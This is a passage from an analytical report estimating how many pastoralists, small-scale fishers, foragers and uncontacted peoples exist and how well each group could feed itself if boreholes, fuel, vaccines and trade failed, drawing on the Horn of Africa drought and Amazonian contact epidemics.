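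Rass defines pastoralists by the share of their farm income that comes from livestock, but the map cannot show income. A count based on it includes shopkeepers in desert villages and misses herders who live among farmers. This may be why Rass counts only 10 million pastoralists in South Asia, while the League for Pastoral Peoples' *Accounting for pastoralists in Kenya* gives about 13 million for India alone.

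The African Union has published a figure of 268 million pastoralists in Africa, five times Rass's estimate for the region south of the Sahara. A broad definition probably explains more of this gap than undercounting does. The African Union's *Policy Framework for Pastoralism in Africa* (2010) describes pastoralism as a way of life, and in some societies the word is an ethnic label that can also apply to people who live in towns. The 268 million may therefore include nearly everyone who lives in pastoral areas. Tufts University's *Pastoralism in Africa* attributes such gaps partly to the difficulty of counting mobile people, but that cannot be the main reason, because censuses would have had to miss about a fifth of the continent's population.

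The estimate of 500 million has the weakest support. Land Portal takes it from a 2019 webinar and says it covers people who get more than half their income from mobile livestock keeping. Rass uses a looser definition, which considers only farm income and includes agropastoralists who get as little as a quarter of it from livestock. Yet the 500 million estimate is four times as large as Rass's, so the stated definitions cannot explain the difference.

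A still larger figure, two billion pastoralists, is circulating in 2026, the United Nations' International Year of Rangelands and Pastoralists. FAO's *Everything you ever wanted to know about rangelands and pastoralists* (2026) estimates that two billion people depend on rangelands, including ranchers and farmers. On Land's *The U.S. has pastoralists. We usually call them ranchers* misreported all of them as pastoralists. Thanawat Tiensin, who heads FAO's animal production division, acknowledged in March that global data on pastoralism are scarce and that countries collect them inconsistently.

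### People whom surveys miss

Official statistics miss many herders. Most household surveys choose their samples from census lists, so families the census missed cannot be chosen. In *Making Pastoralists Count*, Wild, Glowacki and colleagues (2019) instead used satellite images to sample the Nyangatom, about 25,000 herders in south-western Ethiopia. They searched the images for the Nyangatom's ring-shaped camps and treated overgrown ones as abandoned, since livestock keep the plants down in camps that are in use. They found 225 settlements with 3,099 huts, then visited a random sample.

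Ethiopia's livestock survey also leaves out animals in large pastoral areas, and *Spatial analysis of cattle and shoat population in Ethiopia* reports that including them would raise the number of sheep by 40 percent and of goats by 59 percent. Even herders who are counted may be hard to identify. Johnsen, Niamir-Fuller and colleagues (2021) found in *Exploring the information base needed for sustainable management of rangeland resources* that databases often list them simply as farmers or livestock keepers.

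### How many people the herds could feed

The number of animals offers a rough check on these estimates. Herders live mainly on milk, because they can take it without killing the animal. A family that eats as much as five adult men needs 12,500 kilocalories a day, or about 19 litres of milk. If each milking cow can spare one litre a day after feeding her calf, and a quarter of the herd is in milk, the family needs about 77 cattle. It needs somewhat fewer if it also eats meat. Some East African herders also drink blood, which they draw from a vein in a living animal's neck.

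Rass collected estimates of the smallest herd that can support a household, measured in livestock units. One unit is roughly one cow, or six sheep or goats. The estimates were 70 units for the Maasai in 1963, 45 for African pastoralists generally in 1976 and 28 in Kenya in 2001. The livestock researcher Stephen Sandford suggested to Rass that the figure fell because herders were trading more and earning money in other ways, though estimation methods had also improved.

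FAO puts the world's pastoral herds at about one billion animals. If a quarter are cattle or other large animals and the rest are sheep and goats, they equal 375 million units. The table shows how many people they could support if every household had six members and exactly the minimum herd.

| Minimum herd | Households | People |
|---|---|---|
| 70 units (Maasai, 1963) | 5.4 million | 32 million |
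| 45 units (pastoral Africa, 1976) | 8.3 million | 50 million |
| 28 units (Kenya, 2001) | 13.4 million | 80 million |

If there were 500 million pastoralists, the average household would have only 4.5 livestock units. Most people counted in the larger estimates must therefore live mainly on something other than their animals, such as crops or wages, unless FAO's count of animals is far too low.

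The 1963 minimum comes closest to a life without trade. Since herd sizes are very unequal, the number of people who could live mostly on their own animals is probably well below 32 million. In the studies Rass cites, 20 to 60 percent of pastoral households were poor and only 10 to 30 percent were better off. Agropastoralists with enough cropland could also feed themselves, but many are already counted among the billion or so people on small farms who grow enough.

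### A goat for a sack of maize

Virtually all pastoralists exchange livestock products for grain or processed food, according to LandLinks, a US government website on land rights. They do so because meat is worth far more per calorie than grain.

Suppose a goat yields 12 kilograms of meat, fat and organs, which contain about 18,000 kilocalories. In a normal year the goat sells for 40 dollars and maize costs 40 cents a kilogram, so a herder who sells one goat can buy 100 kilograms of maize, which contain 360,000 kilocalories. In a drought, many herders sell thin animals at the same time while grain becomes scarce. If the goat's price falls to 15 dollars and maize rises to 60 cents, the herder can buy only 25 kilograms.

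A family with the food needs of five adult men uses about 4.56 million kilocalories a year. If milk supplies 40 percent, the family must get the other 2.74 million from its goats.

| What the family does with its goats | Energy from each goat (kilocalories) | Goats needed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sells them in a normal year | 360,000 | 8 |
| Sells them in a drought | 90,000 | 30 |
| Eats them | 18,000 | 152 |

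A flock of 100 goats might produce 30 to spare in a good year, so the family could easily sell eight and let the flock grow. In a drought few kids survive, so selling 30 would cut into the breeding stock. The goats would also give less milk, and if milk supplied only 10 percent of the family's food, the family would have to sell about 46 goats. But even at drought prices, selling a goat to buy grain yields five times as much food energy as eating it, if someone nearby has grain to sell.

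If infrastructure failed, the price of animals would probably fall relative to the price of grain, much as it does in a drought. Townspeople without wages could buy little meat, and hungry people would want the cheapest calories. Herders in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, might still find grain because they live near millet farmers who use little fertilizer. Herders who depend on imported wheat or rice would find it much harder to get grain.

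Researchers who followed Turkana herders in northern Kenya in the early 1980s found that milk, meat and blood supplied roughly three-quarters of their food energy. Much of the rest was maize and sugar from trade. Few surveys measure herders' diets separately, and national surveys usually combine herders with other rural people. *The importance and determinants of purchases in rural food consumption in Africa* (Dzanku, Liverpool-Tasie and Reardon, 2024) found that rural households bought 56 percent of their cereals by value in Niger and 25 percent in Ethiopia. Herders who grow no crops are net food buyers, like many small farmers, and the share of cereals they buy must be close to 100 percent, apart from gifts and food aid.

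### Boreholes, drugs and trucks

Motorized boreholes are probably the most important hidden dependence herders have. Before drilling, herders grazed land without permanent water during the rains and went back to rivers and hand-dug wells when the pools dried up. FAO's *Food Security* notes that, with reliable wells, semi-desert can suit year-round use better than grassland that grows only after rain. According to Land Portal, drilling encouraged herders to stay all year, which in some places wiped out the plants that animals like best.

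Take 2,000 cattle that drink 25 litres each a day, or 50 tonnes of water altogether. Lifting it from 150 metres takes:

50,000 kg × 9.8 × 150 m ≈ 73.5 million joules ≈ 20 kilowatt-hours

If one person can deliver 0.3 kilowatt-hours of useful work a day, pumping the herd's water by hand would take 68 people. Most boreholes are also too narrow for a bucket. Nine people could lift the same amount of water from a well 20 metres deep, and Borana herders in southern Ethiopia still pass buckets up from hand-dug wells. Districts with old wells could keep many of their cattle. Where boreholes opened the pasture to grazing, herds would have to leave in the first dry season without fuel, unless they had a solar pump. Many animals would then crowd around the remaining water and run out of grass.

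In earlier droughts, herders moved to wetter areas. ODI, a British research institute, found that this has become increasingly impractical. According to FAO, some countries have closed borders that herders used to cross, and crops now cover some of their old grazing land. Because herders have fewer places to go, being without the boreholes would harm them more today than it did before drilling began.

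#### Vaccines and drugs

Before vaccines, herders kept sick animals apart, avoided places with ticks or tsetse flies, and treated disease with plants. These methods could not stop rinderpest, a virus that killed most of the cattle in much of eastern and southern Africa in the 1890s. Vaccination had eradicated rinderpest by 2011, and herders would keep that benefit even if vaccine production stopped.

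Other epidemics would return more often. Many vaccines need refrigeration and would spoil within days or weeks of a power failure, while drugs against worms and tsetse-borne disease would last until stocks ran out. Herds could survive without vaccines or drugs, as they did for thousands of years, but they would probably be smaller and recover more slowly after droughts. The change would be smaller for poor herders in remote areas. Rass points out that they often have no access to a vet and cannot afford the drugs.

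#### Trucked water and feed

Governments and aid agencies sometimes truck water and fodder to breeding animals during droughts. Herders used to rely on long treks and on spreading their risks. Cullis describes how they kept several kinds of animals, split their herds between places and lent livestock to "stock-friends", who would later help them rebuild. Herders still use many of these methods. Most herds need no trucked supplies in a normal year, so today's numbers could last without them until the next severe drought, when more breeding animals would die.

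#### Phones and markets

Herders now phone relatives to ask about pasture and prices instead of sending scouts on foot or by camel, as they once did. Without phones they would lose time and sometimes animals, but neither herds nor people depend on phones to survive. But a family that had sold its goats and kept the money in a mobile account could not spend it after the network failed.

Long before trucks, camel and donkey caravans carried salt, hides and butter to farming districts and returned with millet, and they could do so again over short distances. They could not replace the ships that bring grain to Somalia and take its sheep to the Gulf, and the country's present population could not live without imported food. Rass estimated that 97 percent of Somalis were pastoralists or agropastoralists, so there are few specialist grain farmers nearby to trade with.

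#### Food aid

When trade failed in the past, families turned to friends with whom they exchanged livestock, farming relatives and wild plants, but many still starved. Food aid has since kept more people alive through droughts, including many who no longer own enough animals to live on. This aid depends on foreign harvests, ships and trucks, so infrastructure loss would end most of it. The poorest herding households would then need help from neighbours who were losing income themselves.

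### The Horn of Africa drought, 2020 to 2023

Five rainy seasons in a row failed in much of Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia from late 2020 to the end of 2022. Pasture and water ran out, and more than 13 million animals died, according to UN figures. The surviving animals gave little milk and sold for low prices. Grain prices rose because local harvests had failed and, from February 2022, Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted wheat exports. Herders had fewer animals to sell and could buy less food with the money from each one.

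Researchers from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and Imperial College London estimated that the crisis caused 43,000 more deaths than usual in Somalia in 2022, about half of them among children under five. The estimate comes from a statistical model and covers farmers and displaced people as well as herders. Conflict and disease contributed to the deaths, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of losing livestock.

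Somalia's 2011 famine killed about 258,000 people between late 2010 and early 2012, far more than the 2022 drought did, even though the 2011 drought was shorter. In 2011, aid arrived late, and the armed group al-Shabaab kept much of it out of the areas it controlled. In 2022, aid agencies began sooner and reached millions of people with food and cash, although fighting still cut off some districts. This faster response was probably a major reason fewer people died.

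Boreholes, trucks, phones and ports still worked during the 2022 drought, so a similar drought during infrastructure loss would probably kill a much larger share of the herders it affected. In a year of good rain, most herds would still have grass and give milk, and families with many animals might manage for some time with little grain. But the Horn of Africa also had severe droughts in 2011 and 2017, so an infrastructure loss lasting several years could easily coincide with another drought.

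## Small-scale fisheries as food without industrial farming

Wild fish need no fertilizer, feed or irrigation, so people who live near water could keep eating them after farm inputs stopped. Most of these people rely on small-scale fisheries, which use simple gear, a lot of labour and small boats or none. *Illuminating Hidden Harvests* (FAO, Duke University and WorldFish, 2023) put the small-scale catch at 36.9 million tonnes a year, about 40 percent of all wild-caught fish. *Illuminating the multidimensional contributions of small-scale fisheries* (Basurto, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) raised the estimate slightly to 37.3 million tonnes, with a range of 27 to 53 million. About two-thirds comes from the sea and the rest from lakes, rivers and wetlands.

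### Who counts as depending on fish

| Group, 2016 | People (millions) |
|---|---|
| Work in small-scale fisheries for pay or profit (27.5 million of them catch fish; the rest make gear, process or trade) | 60.2 |
| Catch or process fish mainly for their own household | 52.8 |
| Other members of these workers' households | 378.7 |
| Total | 491.7 |

The total is about one person in fifteen, but few of these people live mainly on fish. A household can count if one member fished to feed the family once in the past year. *Fishing for subsistence constitutes a livelihood safety net* (Virdin, Basurto and colleagues, 2023) includes more detailed surveys from seven countries, where people who fished for their own use averaged 4.2 hours of fishing a week. Many also farm, including about 90 percent of those in Myanmar. Adding fishing households to the billion or so people on small farms who grow enough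 would therefore count many people twice.

The catch estimate is based on case studies of 58 countries and territories, where local experts compiled existing records for 2013 to 2017. These places account for 69 percent of the reported marine catch and 63 percent of the inland catch, and the researchers extrapolated to the rest of the world. They estimated the number of people from surveys in 78 countries, of which only 32 recorded fishing for home use. The later papers use the same data and share several researchers, so they do not independently confirm the results.

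Each country's experts used a local definition of "small-scale", so a boat that counts in one country may be too large to count in another. The International Collective in Support of Fishworkers (ICSF) calls the study arguably the most comprehensive so far on small-scale fisheries, but "not enough".

The largest gap in the data is in inland fisheries. People catch fish in ditches, ponds and swamps that officials rarely visit, and often eat the catch at home. Basurto and colleagues' inland estimate of 12.2 million tonnes is almost exactly what governments report to FAO for all inland fishing, so it probably leaves out much of the same unreported catch. They acknowledge that earlier models, based mostly on non-fisheries data, gave higher totals.

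### How many people the catch could feed

Suppose that people can eat 70 percent of a fish's weight, and that 100 grams of the edible part contain 120 kilocalories and 18 grams of protein. A kilogram of fish as caught then supplies 840 kilocalories and 126 grams of protein. If an average person needs 2,100 kilocalories and 50 grams of protein a day, the whole small-scale catch could cover:

energy: 37.3 billion kg × 840 ÷ (365 × 2,100) ≈ 41 million people

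protein: 37.3 billion kg × 126 ÷ (365 × 50) ≈ 258 million people

If the true inland catch were twice the estimate, it would supply enough energy for only another 13 million people.

The next table shows how much fish each person would get if different groups shared it equally. The first row uses Virdin and colleagues' average for 14 countries, where about 112.5 million people live in households that fish for their own food.

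| Who shares the fish | Fish per person per day | Energy (kilocalories) | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households that fish for themselves, sharing only their own catch | 74 g | 62 | 9 g |
| All 492 million dependants, sharing the whole small-scale catch | 208 g | 174 | 26 g |
| Everyone in the world, sharing the whole small-scale catch | 12 g | 10 | Under 2 g |

Households that fish for themselves get almost a fifth of their protein from their catch but only 3 percent of their energy. Most of them could not get enough energy just by eating much more fish. A person who ate only fish would need about 2.5 kilograms of whole fish a day, which contains 315 grams of protein, more than the liver can safely process for long. People who live almost entirely on animals also eat a lot of fat, such as seal blubber, but most fishing households need grain, roots or coconuts instead.

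Fish matters more for nutrients that grain and roots lack. Basurto and colleagues estimate that small-scale fisheries could supply an average of 20 percent of the intake of six nutrients for the 2.3 billion people who live within 20 kilometres of a coast or large body of inland water. The catch could supply 50 percent of their omega-3 fats and 28 percent of their selenium, but only 11 to 12 percent of their calcium and zinc, 9 percent of their iron and 3 percent of their vitamin A. The researchers calculated these figures by dividing the catch among people nearby, rather than by recording what they ate.

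### Engines, nets and ice

About 3.7 million boats fished at sea in 2015. Small-scale boats with engines made up 57 percent of them, and boats without engines about 32 percent. Nearly two-thirds of small-scale boats at sea therefore had engines, and if industrial supplies stopped, their crews would run out of fuel long before their nets wore out.

| Supply | How long it might last | What could replace it |
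|---|---|---|
| Ice | A day or two without power | Drying, smoking, salting, fermenting |
| Fuel | Weeks, or longer with rationing | Paddles and sails |
| Nylon nets | One to three years, with repairs | Nets of cotton or plant fibre, traps, fish fences |
| Steel hooks | Several years | Hooks made from scrap wire |

West African catches in the 1950s give a rough idea of what people can catch with few engines. According to Hakai Magazine's *West Africa's Artisanal Fishers Rival the Industrial Fleet*, 750,000 small-scale fishers caught 540,000 tonnes of fish a year, or 720 kilograms each, while the industrial fleet caught about 30 tonnes per fisher. Today, the world's small-scale catch is about 1.4 tonnes for each person who catches fish for a living. If that fell to 720 kilograms, the total would fall 47 percent, to about 20 million tonnes. West Africans in the 1950s faced less competition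 for fish, so this estimate is optimistic. But today's fishers would start with nylon nets, which often catch about twice as many fish as cotton ones.

Without urea and new hybrid seed, the invented Malawian family would be short of about 4,100 kilocalories a day. If the family lived beside a lake, one member who caught 720 kilograms of fish a year would bring home about 2 kilograms a day, enough to cover 40 percent of the gap. The family could cover more of it by trading fish for maize, if a neighbour had maize to spare. But a full-time fisher would have less time to hoe and weed.

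People can also fish without a boat by gathering shellfish at low tide, casting nets from the bank, or setting bamboo traps where floodwater drains off the fields. Traps are especially useful to farmers because they work unattended. FAO, Duke University and WorldFish found that the smallest-scale fisheries supply less than 1 percent of the small-scale marine catch but 12.9 percent of the inland catch. The true shares are probably higher, since officials often miss people who fish on foot.

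#### Keeping fish without ice

Unchilled fish can spoil within a day in the tropics, so fishers without ice have to sell their catch nearby or preserve it. The United Nations' *Small-scale fishing, including subsistence fishing* lists chilling, salting and drying as common ways to handle a small-scale catch. Sardine-sized fish dry on racks in a few days of sun and lose about three-quarters of their weight, which makes them easier to carry. Drying often fails in the rainy season, when flies and mould ruin the fish. Smoking works in wet weather but uses a lot of firewood. Heavy salting takes about a kilogram of salt for every three kilograms of fish, so it would be easier for coastal people who can evaporate seawater than for people on an inland lake.

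### When fuel runs short

Aguilar (2026) reports in *Fuel Shortage Strangles Fishing Industry in Sancti Spíritus, Halving Fish Catches* that a diesel shortage in the Cuban province left only 5 of 14 fishing brigades able to work each day. The provincial company caught 8 tonnes of fish, compared with the usual 15 to 18 for the time of year. If all 14 brigades normally work, the number at work fell by 64 percent but the catch fell by only 47 to 56 percent. The remaining crews may have caught more because they faced less competition, or managers may have given the diesel to the best crews. With no fuel at all, the loss would have been larger unless the crews could row.

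*Fish prices quadruple as fishermen struggle to access fuel* (Viano, 2026) reports that fish prices in Malawi rose fourfold during a two-month fuel shortage. Traders also need fuel to bring fish from the lakes to the towns, so the price rise does not mean that the catch fell by three-quarters. Fish may have stayed much cheaper at the landing beaches.

Expensive fuel can also keep boats in port. *Fishers’ fuel expenses remain high despite price rollback* (Tugalon, 2026) reports that small fishers in the Philippines had been losing income for more than three months by late June. *Diesel is so costly commercial fishermen can't afford to leave the dock* (Fortune, 2026) describes the same problem in the United States. Neither article shows how much the catch fell, but in both countries a trip is worth making only if selling the fish covers the cost of the diesel.

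The end of exports would reduce the loss for local people. In the countries with good data, about 74 percent of the small-scale marine catch stayed in the fishers' home markets, and the rest went abroad. If the catch fell by 47 percent and all of it stayed in the country, the local supply would fall by only 28 percent, from 74 to 53 percent of the original catch.

### Would there be more fish or fewer?

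Industrial fleets catch about 55 million tonnes of fish a year, and they would stop when their fuel ran out. Fish stocks can recover quickly when boats stay in port. After both world wars, North Sea trawlers at first caught far more per day than they had before the wars. Sardines and anchovies, which make up a large part of the small-scale marine catch, can multiply within a few years. In West Africa, where factories turn some of these fish into fish meal, canoe fishers could benefit from both the larger stocks and the factories' closure. Offshore tuna would recover too, but few people could reach them by canoe.

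Inland waters would get almost no such relief, because small-scale fishers already take nearly the whole inland catch. About 68 percent of the people who fish for their own table do so inland, and many more hungry people could reach a lake or river on foot. A simple model shows what crowding could do:

yearly growth of the stock = r × stock × (1 − stock ÷ capacity)

Here r is how fast the fish multiply when they have plenty of room, and capacity is the largest stock the water can support. In a lake with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes and an r of 0.8, a stock of 500 tonnes grows by 200 tonnes a year, so people can catch 200 tonnes every year without reducing it. If newcomers raise the catch to 300 tonnes, the stock falls to 400 tonnes after one year, 292 after two and 157 after three. In the fourth year, the remaining stock plus that year's growth comes to less than 300 tonnes.

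Real stocks would usually decline more slowly, because each fisher catches less as fish become scarce. Many floodplain fish also breed in their first year, so a good flood can restore them quickly. Villages might limit fishing by closing some waters or banning fine-mesh nets. In the 51 countries whose policies Basurto and colleagues examined, 64 percent of the small-scale catch comes from fisheries that the fishers have no formal right to help manage. Local customs may still restrict who fishes there and when.

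Sea fishing would therefore probably improve after the first year or two for people who had canoes and nets. Crowded lakes and rivers would probably yield more for a season or two and then less than they do now.

### Where fish could matter most

**Pacific islands.** Small-scale fisheries supply 85 percent of the fish and shellfish eaten by people near water in Oceania. Basurto and colleagues estimate the marine catch at 52.6 kilograms per person a year, compared with 14.3 in Asia. These are probably averages of national figures, since dividing Asia's whole small-scale catch by its population gives only about 5 kilograms. A catch of 52.6 kilograms a year supplies only about 120 kilocalories a day. Taro, breadfruit and coconuts could provide the rest on islands where they are plentiful, and coconuts would also supply fat. Crowded atolls have little soil and rely heavily on imported rice and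 flour.

**The Mekong.** Virdin and colleagues report that 17 percent of people in Laos fish for home use, as do a quarter of those in Savannakhet province. Many of these families also grow rain-fed rice, which supplies the energy that fish lacks. They ferment fish to keep it for months, but this requires salt.

About 91 percent of people in Bangladesh who fish for their own use fish inland. The monsoon flood brings fish onto the floodplains, within reach of landless families, although owners and leaseholders control some of the water. Fishing could improve the diets of the many rural families who grow no rice, but they would still depend on landowners for most of their calories.

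Africa's inland fisheries could supply 32 percent of the intake of the six nutrients for 146 million people. Virdin and colleagues cite research from Malawi, Uganda and Tanzania in which households near small-scale fisheries were 13 percent more likely to have adequate food than those farthest away. Better trade near the fisheries may explain part of the difference. Without industrial inputs, fishers on Uganda's lakes could still trade dried fish for crops from farms that use almost no fertilizer, but Malawi's maize harvest would shrink just as more people turned to the lakes for food.

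## Foragers and uncontacted peoples

Foragers get most of their food by hunting, gathering and fishing for home use. They need almost nothing from industry, but there are very few of them. Most people whom researchers call hunter-gatherers now eat a good deal of farmed food.

### How many people still forage

No reliable worldwide count of hunter-gatherers exists. The anthropologists Kramer and Codding write that they made up an estimated 1 percent of humanity in the 1960s and a far smaller share today. The 1960s figure is probably a mistake, since 1 percent would have been 30 million people. Other writers cite the same source, the 1968 book *Man the Hunter*, as giving 1 percent for the year 1500 and 0.001 percent, or about 30,000 people, for 1960.

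Counting everyone who belongs to a people with a foraging past gives much larger numbers. *Hunter-Gatherers and their Neighbors in Asia, Africa, and South America* (Ikeya and Hitchcock, 2016) lists at least 150 such peoples in Asia, 200 in Africa and 90 in South America. They include a few hundred Mlabri in Laos and Thailand and more than 70,000 Baka in central Africa. The Batwa are 1.1 percent of the population of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which would have been about 900,000 people in 2016. *Characteristics of Hunter-gatherers in Asia* (Hitchcock, 2021) also includes Japan's 25,000 to 50,000 Ainu, most of whom live and work much as other Japanese people do.

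For infrastructure loss, foragers should be counted by where their food comes from, although counting by identity makes sense for questions of land rights and culture. In *The Cambridge Encyclopedia of Hunters and Gatherers*, Lee and Daly define foraging as living on wild food, with no domestic plants and no domestic animals except dogs. They add that social organization and world-view also help define hunter-gatherers, because nearly all of them now mix foraging with something else.

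About 1,000 people in northern Tanzania identify as Hadza, but far fewer get most of their calories from wild food. *Evidence against the “anomalous-is-bad” stereotype in Hadza hunter gatherers* estimates that 300 do, while *Oral health in transition* puts the number at about 150. The estimates may differ partly because people move between camps and villages. Roughly 15 percent of people in the camps take up a more settled life each year. If none of them went back, the number of foragers would fall from 300 to about 130 in five years.

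Lee and Daly write that hundreds of thousands of people are a generation or two removed from foraging. If there are 500,000, and 15 to 30 percent of them forage as much as the Hadza in the camps do, the world has 75,000 to 150,000 foragers. The Hadza are known for how much they still forage, so that share may be too high, but 500,000 seems too low given the Batwa figure. A total between 50,000 and 250,000 seems plausible, or at most about three in every 100,000 people worldwide.

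Foragers are also a tiny part of the "forest peoples" in development reports. Our World's *Seeing the people for the trees* gives estimates of 250 million to over a billion forest people. Most of them must be farmers who also use the forest.

### How much of their food is wild

According to *Oral health in transition*, no population in Africa lives entirely on wild food any more. The anthropologist Richard Lee found that wild food supplied about 85 percent of the diet of the Ju/'hoansi San in Botswana in 1964, but perhaps 30 percent by the late 1980s. The rest was milk and meat from livestock, maize meal from shops, and drought relief.

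The Aché of Paraguay lived by hunting and gathering until the 1970s but now mostly grow or buy their food. Cultural Survival lists them among the peoples who no longer have enough land to live by foraging. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* treats the Tsimane of Bolivia, who often appear in studies of foraging, as farmers who also hunt, gather and fish. They get roughly two-thirds of their calories from starchy crops, mainly plantains and rice, and grow most of these themselves with few bought inputs, so they could feed themselves without grid power.

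*Hunter-Gatherer Social Networks and Reproductive Success* reports that foraging makes up 76.5 percent of the subsistence activities of the Agta in one part of the Philippines. This figure measures activity rather than diet, and a family that spends most of its working time fishing may still trade much of the catch for rice. The Batek of Malaysia trade rattan and other forest products for food, and the BaYaka of the Congo Basin combine foraging with crops, wage labour and trade, as *Girls in early childhood increase food returns of nursing women* describes.

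Forest foragers may need to trade with farmers to survive. Ikeya and Hitchcock describe a long dispute among anthropologists over whether people can live in tropical rainforest without farmed starch such as manioc. Farmers in the Congo Basin use almost no fertilizer, so foragers there could go on exchanging meat for manioc without industry. The Ju/'hoansi would have a harder time, because maize meal and drought relief arrive by truck. BaYaka men who hunt with guns would run out of cartridges and have to rely on spears and nets.

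### Counting uncontacted peoples

Uncontacted peoples know that other societies exist and have chosen to stay apart from them, often because of what happened to their ancestors or neighbours. International guidelines recognize their right to do so.

Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous rights, gives the fullest count in *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025). It finds credible evidence of at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups.

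| Place | Uncontacted peoples and groups |
|---|---|
| Brazil | 124 |
| Peru | 28 |
| Colombia | 18 |
| Bolivia | 13 |
| Venezuela | 4 |
| Ecuador | 3 |
| Paraguay | 1 |
| West Papua (the Indonesian half of New Guinea) | 2, possibly up to 10 |
| Rest of Indonesia | 4 |
| India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands | 2 |

The rows add up to 199, which is more than the world total, presumably because three peoples live on both sides of a border and the total counts them once. About 95 percent of the groups are in the Amazon. Including groups with weaker evidence from other places, such as Suriname and Papua New Guinea, could raise the total to 225.

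In 2000, Survival International estimated that there were only 70 groups. The increase since then reflects better monitoring and more intrusion into the forests, rather than growth in the number of groups. Investigators usually work from indirect evidence such as footprints, abandoned shelters, gardens and hunting trails. Before adding a group that was not already widely known, Survival International required either direct accounts from at least two sources or government-verified evidence.

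Brazil's share is so large partly because its Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, lists every group separately, so the uncontacted Yanomami in Brazil count as eight. Venezuela may have up to five such groups, but they count as one people. The total of 124 also implies more certainty than FUNAI's register supports. In recent years the register has held 114 reports of isolated groups, of which the agency had confirmed 28. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, wrote of "more than 50" isolated societies in the region.

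Group sizes are mostly guesses. The largest known group, the Mashco Piro of Peru, numbers around 750, and about 500 Hongana Manyawa in Indonesia live without contact. Some groups have only a few survivors. Indian census takers, looking from a distance, saw 15 Sentinelese in the Andaman Islands in 2011, but there are probably more. If the other 194 groups average 50 people, the world has about 11,000 uncontacted people. The total would be about 5,000 if the average were 20, and about 21,000 if it were 100.

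Survival International describes most uncontacted peoples as nomadic hunter-gatherers, but some plant gardens. Lee and Daly report that farming replaced foraging in Amazonia several thousand years ago, and that many groups returned to a mobile life after the European conquest because moving around made them harder to exploit.

### Little to lose from a blackout

Infrastructure loss would affect uncontacted peoples the least. They buy no fertilizer, seed or fuel, and they don't need pumps to get water. Most have some metal tools, which they trade for, take from nearby settlements or find washed up on shore, and these would last for years. The Sentinelese also came through the 2004 tsunami, which devastated people around them. An Indian Coast Guard helicopter crew that flew over their island days later saw no sign that anyone had been harmed.

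Other people's use of their land threatens uncontacted peoples. Survival International estimates that logging endangers 64 percent of the groups it could assess, mining 41 percent, drug trafficking 32 percent and missionaries 16 percent. It expects almost half of all groups to disappear within ten years if nothing changes. That is a campaign group's judgement rather than a statistical forecast, but governments often protect these groups poorly. In November 2026, *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people’s territory* (Heath, 2026) reported a new setback in Peru, where the Mashco Piro live.

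The same month, about 20 members of an isolated Awá group in Brazil came out of the forest looking for food, according to Outlook India's *From Hunting In Forests To Seeking Food* (2026). The government responded with protective measures (Associated Press, *A group of isolated Indigenous people in Brazil was seen*, 2026). Rao (2026), in *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food*, attributes the request to the destruction of their forest, so industry can cause hunger even among people who need nothing from it. Their Guajajara neighbours, who patrol the land against illegal loggers, had already planted yams for them.

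Infrastructure loss would stop most industrial logging and mining, which would help these groups. But it would also halt the patrols that keep intruders out, and hungry people might move into the forests to hunt, bringing infections with them.

### Deaths after first contact

Diseases such as measles die out in small populations because they run out of people to infect. Walker and colleagues cite a study of English and Welsh towns in which measles persisted only in those with more than about 250,000 people. In an isolated group, nobody born since the last outbreak is immune. When the virus returns, adults and children fall ill together, and few people are well enough to fetch food and water or care for the sick. Low genetic diversity may also make epidemics worse, but survival has improved too quickly for genes to be the main cause of their severity.

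Walker and colleagues compiled records of 117 epidemics in 59 Amazonian societies between 1875 and 2008. On average an epidemic killed 25 percent of the population within a year. The median was 18 percent, or 32 deaths in a group of 180, and the range ran from less than 1 percent to 97 percent. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three-quarters of the outbreaks. Deaths fell with time since peaceful contact, roughly according to this formula:

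share who die in an epidemic = 0.26 × e^(−0.036 × years since contact)

This model estimates death rates of 26 percent at contact, 13 percent after 20 years and about 1 percent after a century. Time since contact explains only 19 percent of the variation, so the model predicts any single outbreak poorly. Death rates also fell over the calendar years, and a separate model estimates 24 percent for contact in 1963 and 10 percent in 2015.

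Survival International gives a much higher figure, stating that disease typically kills more than 80 percent of the members of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon. The lower figure is for a single epidemic, and a people usually suffers several. If each epidemic kills a quarter of the population and there are no births in between, 24 percent of the original population remains after five epidemics and 18 percent after six. Figures in *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil* show that some peoples' populations fell much faster.

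| People | Period | Fall in population |
|---|---|---|
| Xokleng of Santa Catarina | 1941–43 | 74 to 82 percent |
| Nambikwara | 1948–56 | 90 percent |
| Asurini | 1953–62 | 82 percent |
| Munduruku | 1875–1956 | 93 percent |

The Munduruku population fell by an average of about 3 percent a year over 81 years, so the loss reflects a long decline rather than the shock of first contact. Violence and the loss of land also killed many people in this period, and records rarely separate those deaths from deaths by disease.

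#### Can medical care prevent the deaths?

Hill, one of the three researchers behind the Amazonian study, was present soon after several first contacts and believes doctors can bring deaths close to zero. In one band of 25 Aché contacted in 1978, one person died of a contact-related cause, and in another group of 35 nobody did. Both groups had antibiotics, food and people to nurse them. But the care has to last for years. Missionaries looked after the Yora in Peru for up to six months, and when the missionaries went on leave, dozens of Yora died within weeks.

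Survival International opposes any attempt at contact, however well prepared. It cites Sydney Possuelo, who had doctors, medicines and a helicopter when he led FUNAI's contact with the Arara in 1981, and still saw people die. Brazil later adopted a policy of not seeking contact. The two Aché successes involve only 60 people, so they show that good care can work but not how often it would. These peoples also have a right to refuse contact, even when it is medically safe.

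If infrastructure failed, hardly any medical teams would be available, vaccines would spoil, antibiotics would run out, and most contact would be accidental. Death rates would probably be closer to those of the 1960s than to the 10 percent modelled for 2015.

Peoples who survive contact can recover quickly. Walker and colleagues report growth of nearly 4 percent a year within a decade of contact. The Matis of Brazil lost more than half their people in the year after contact in the 1970s. They have since grown from a low of 87 to around 500, also about 4 percent a year. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* puts the minimum population for reasonable long-term prospects at around 30 to 50 people.

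### How many people could live by foraging?

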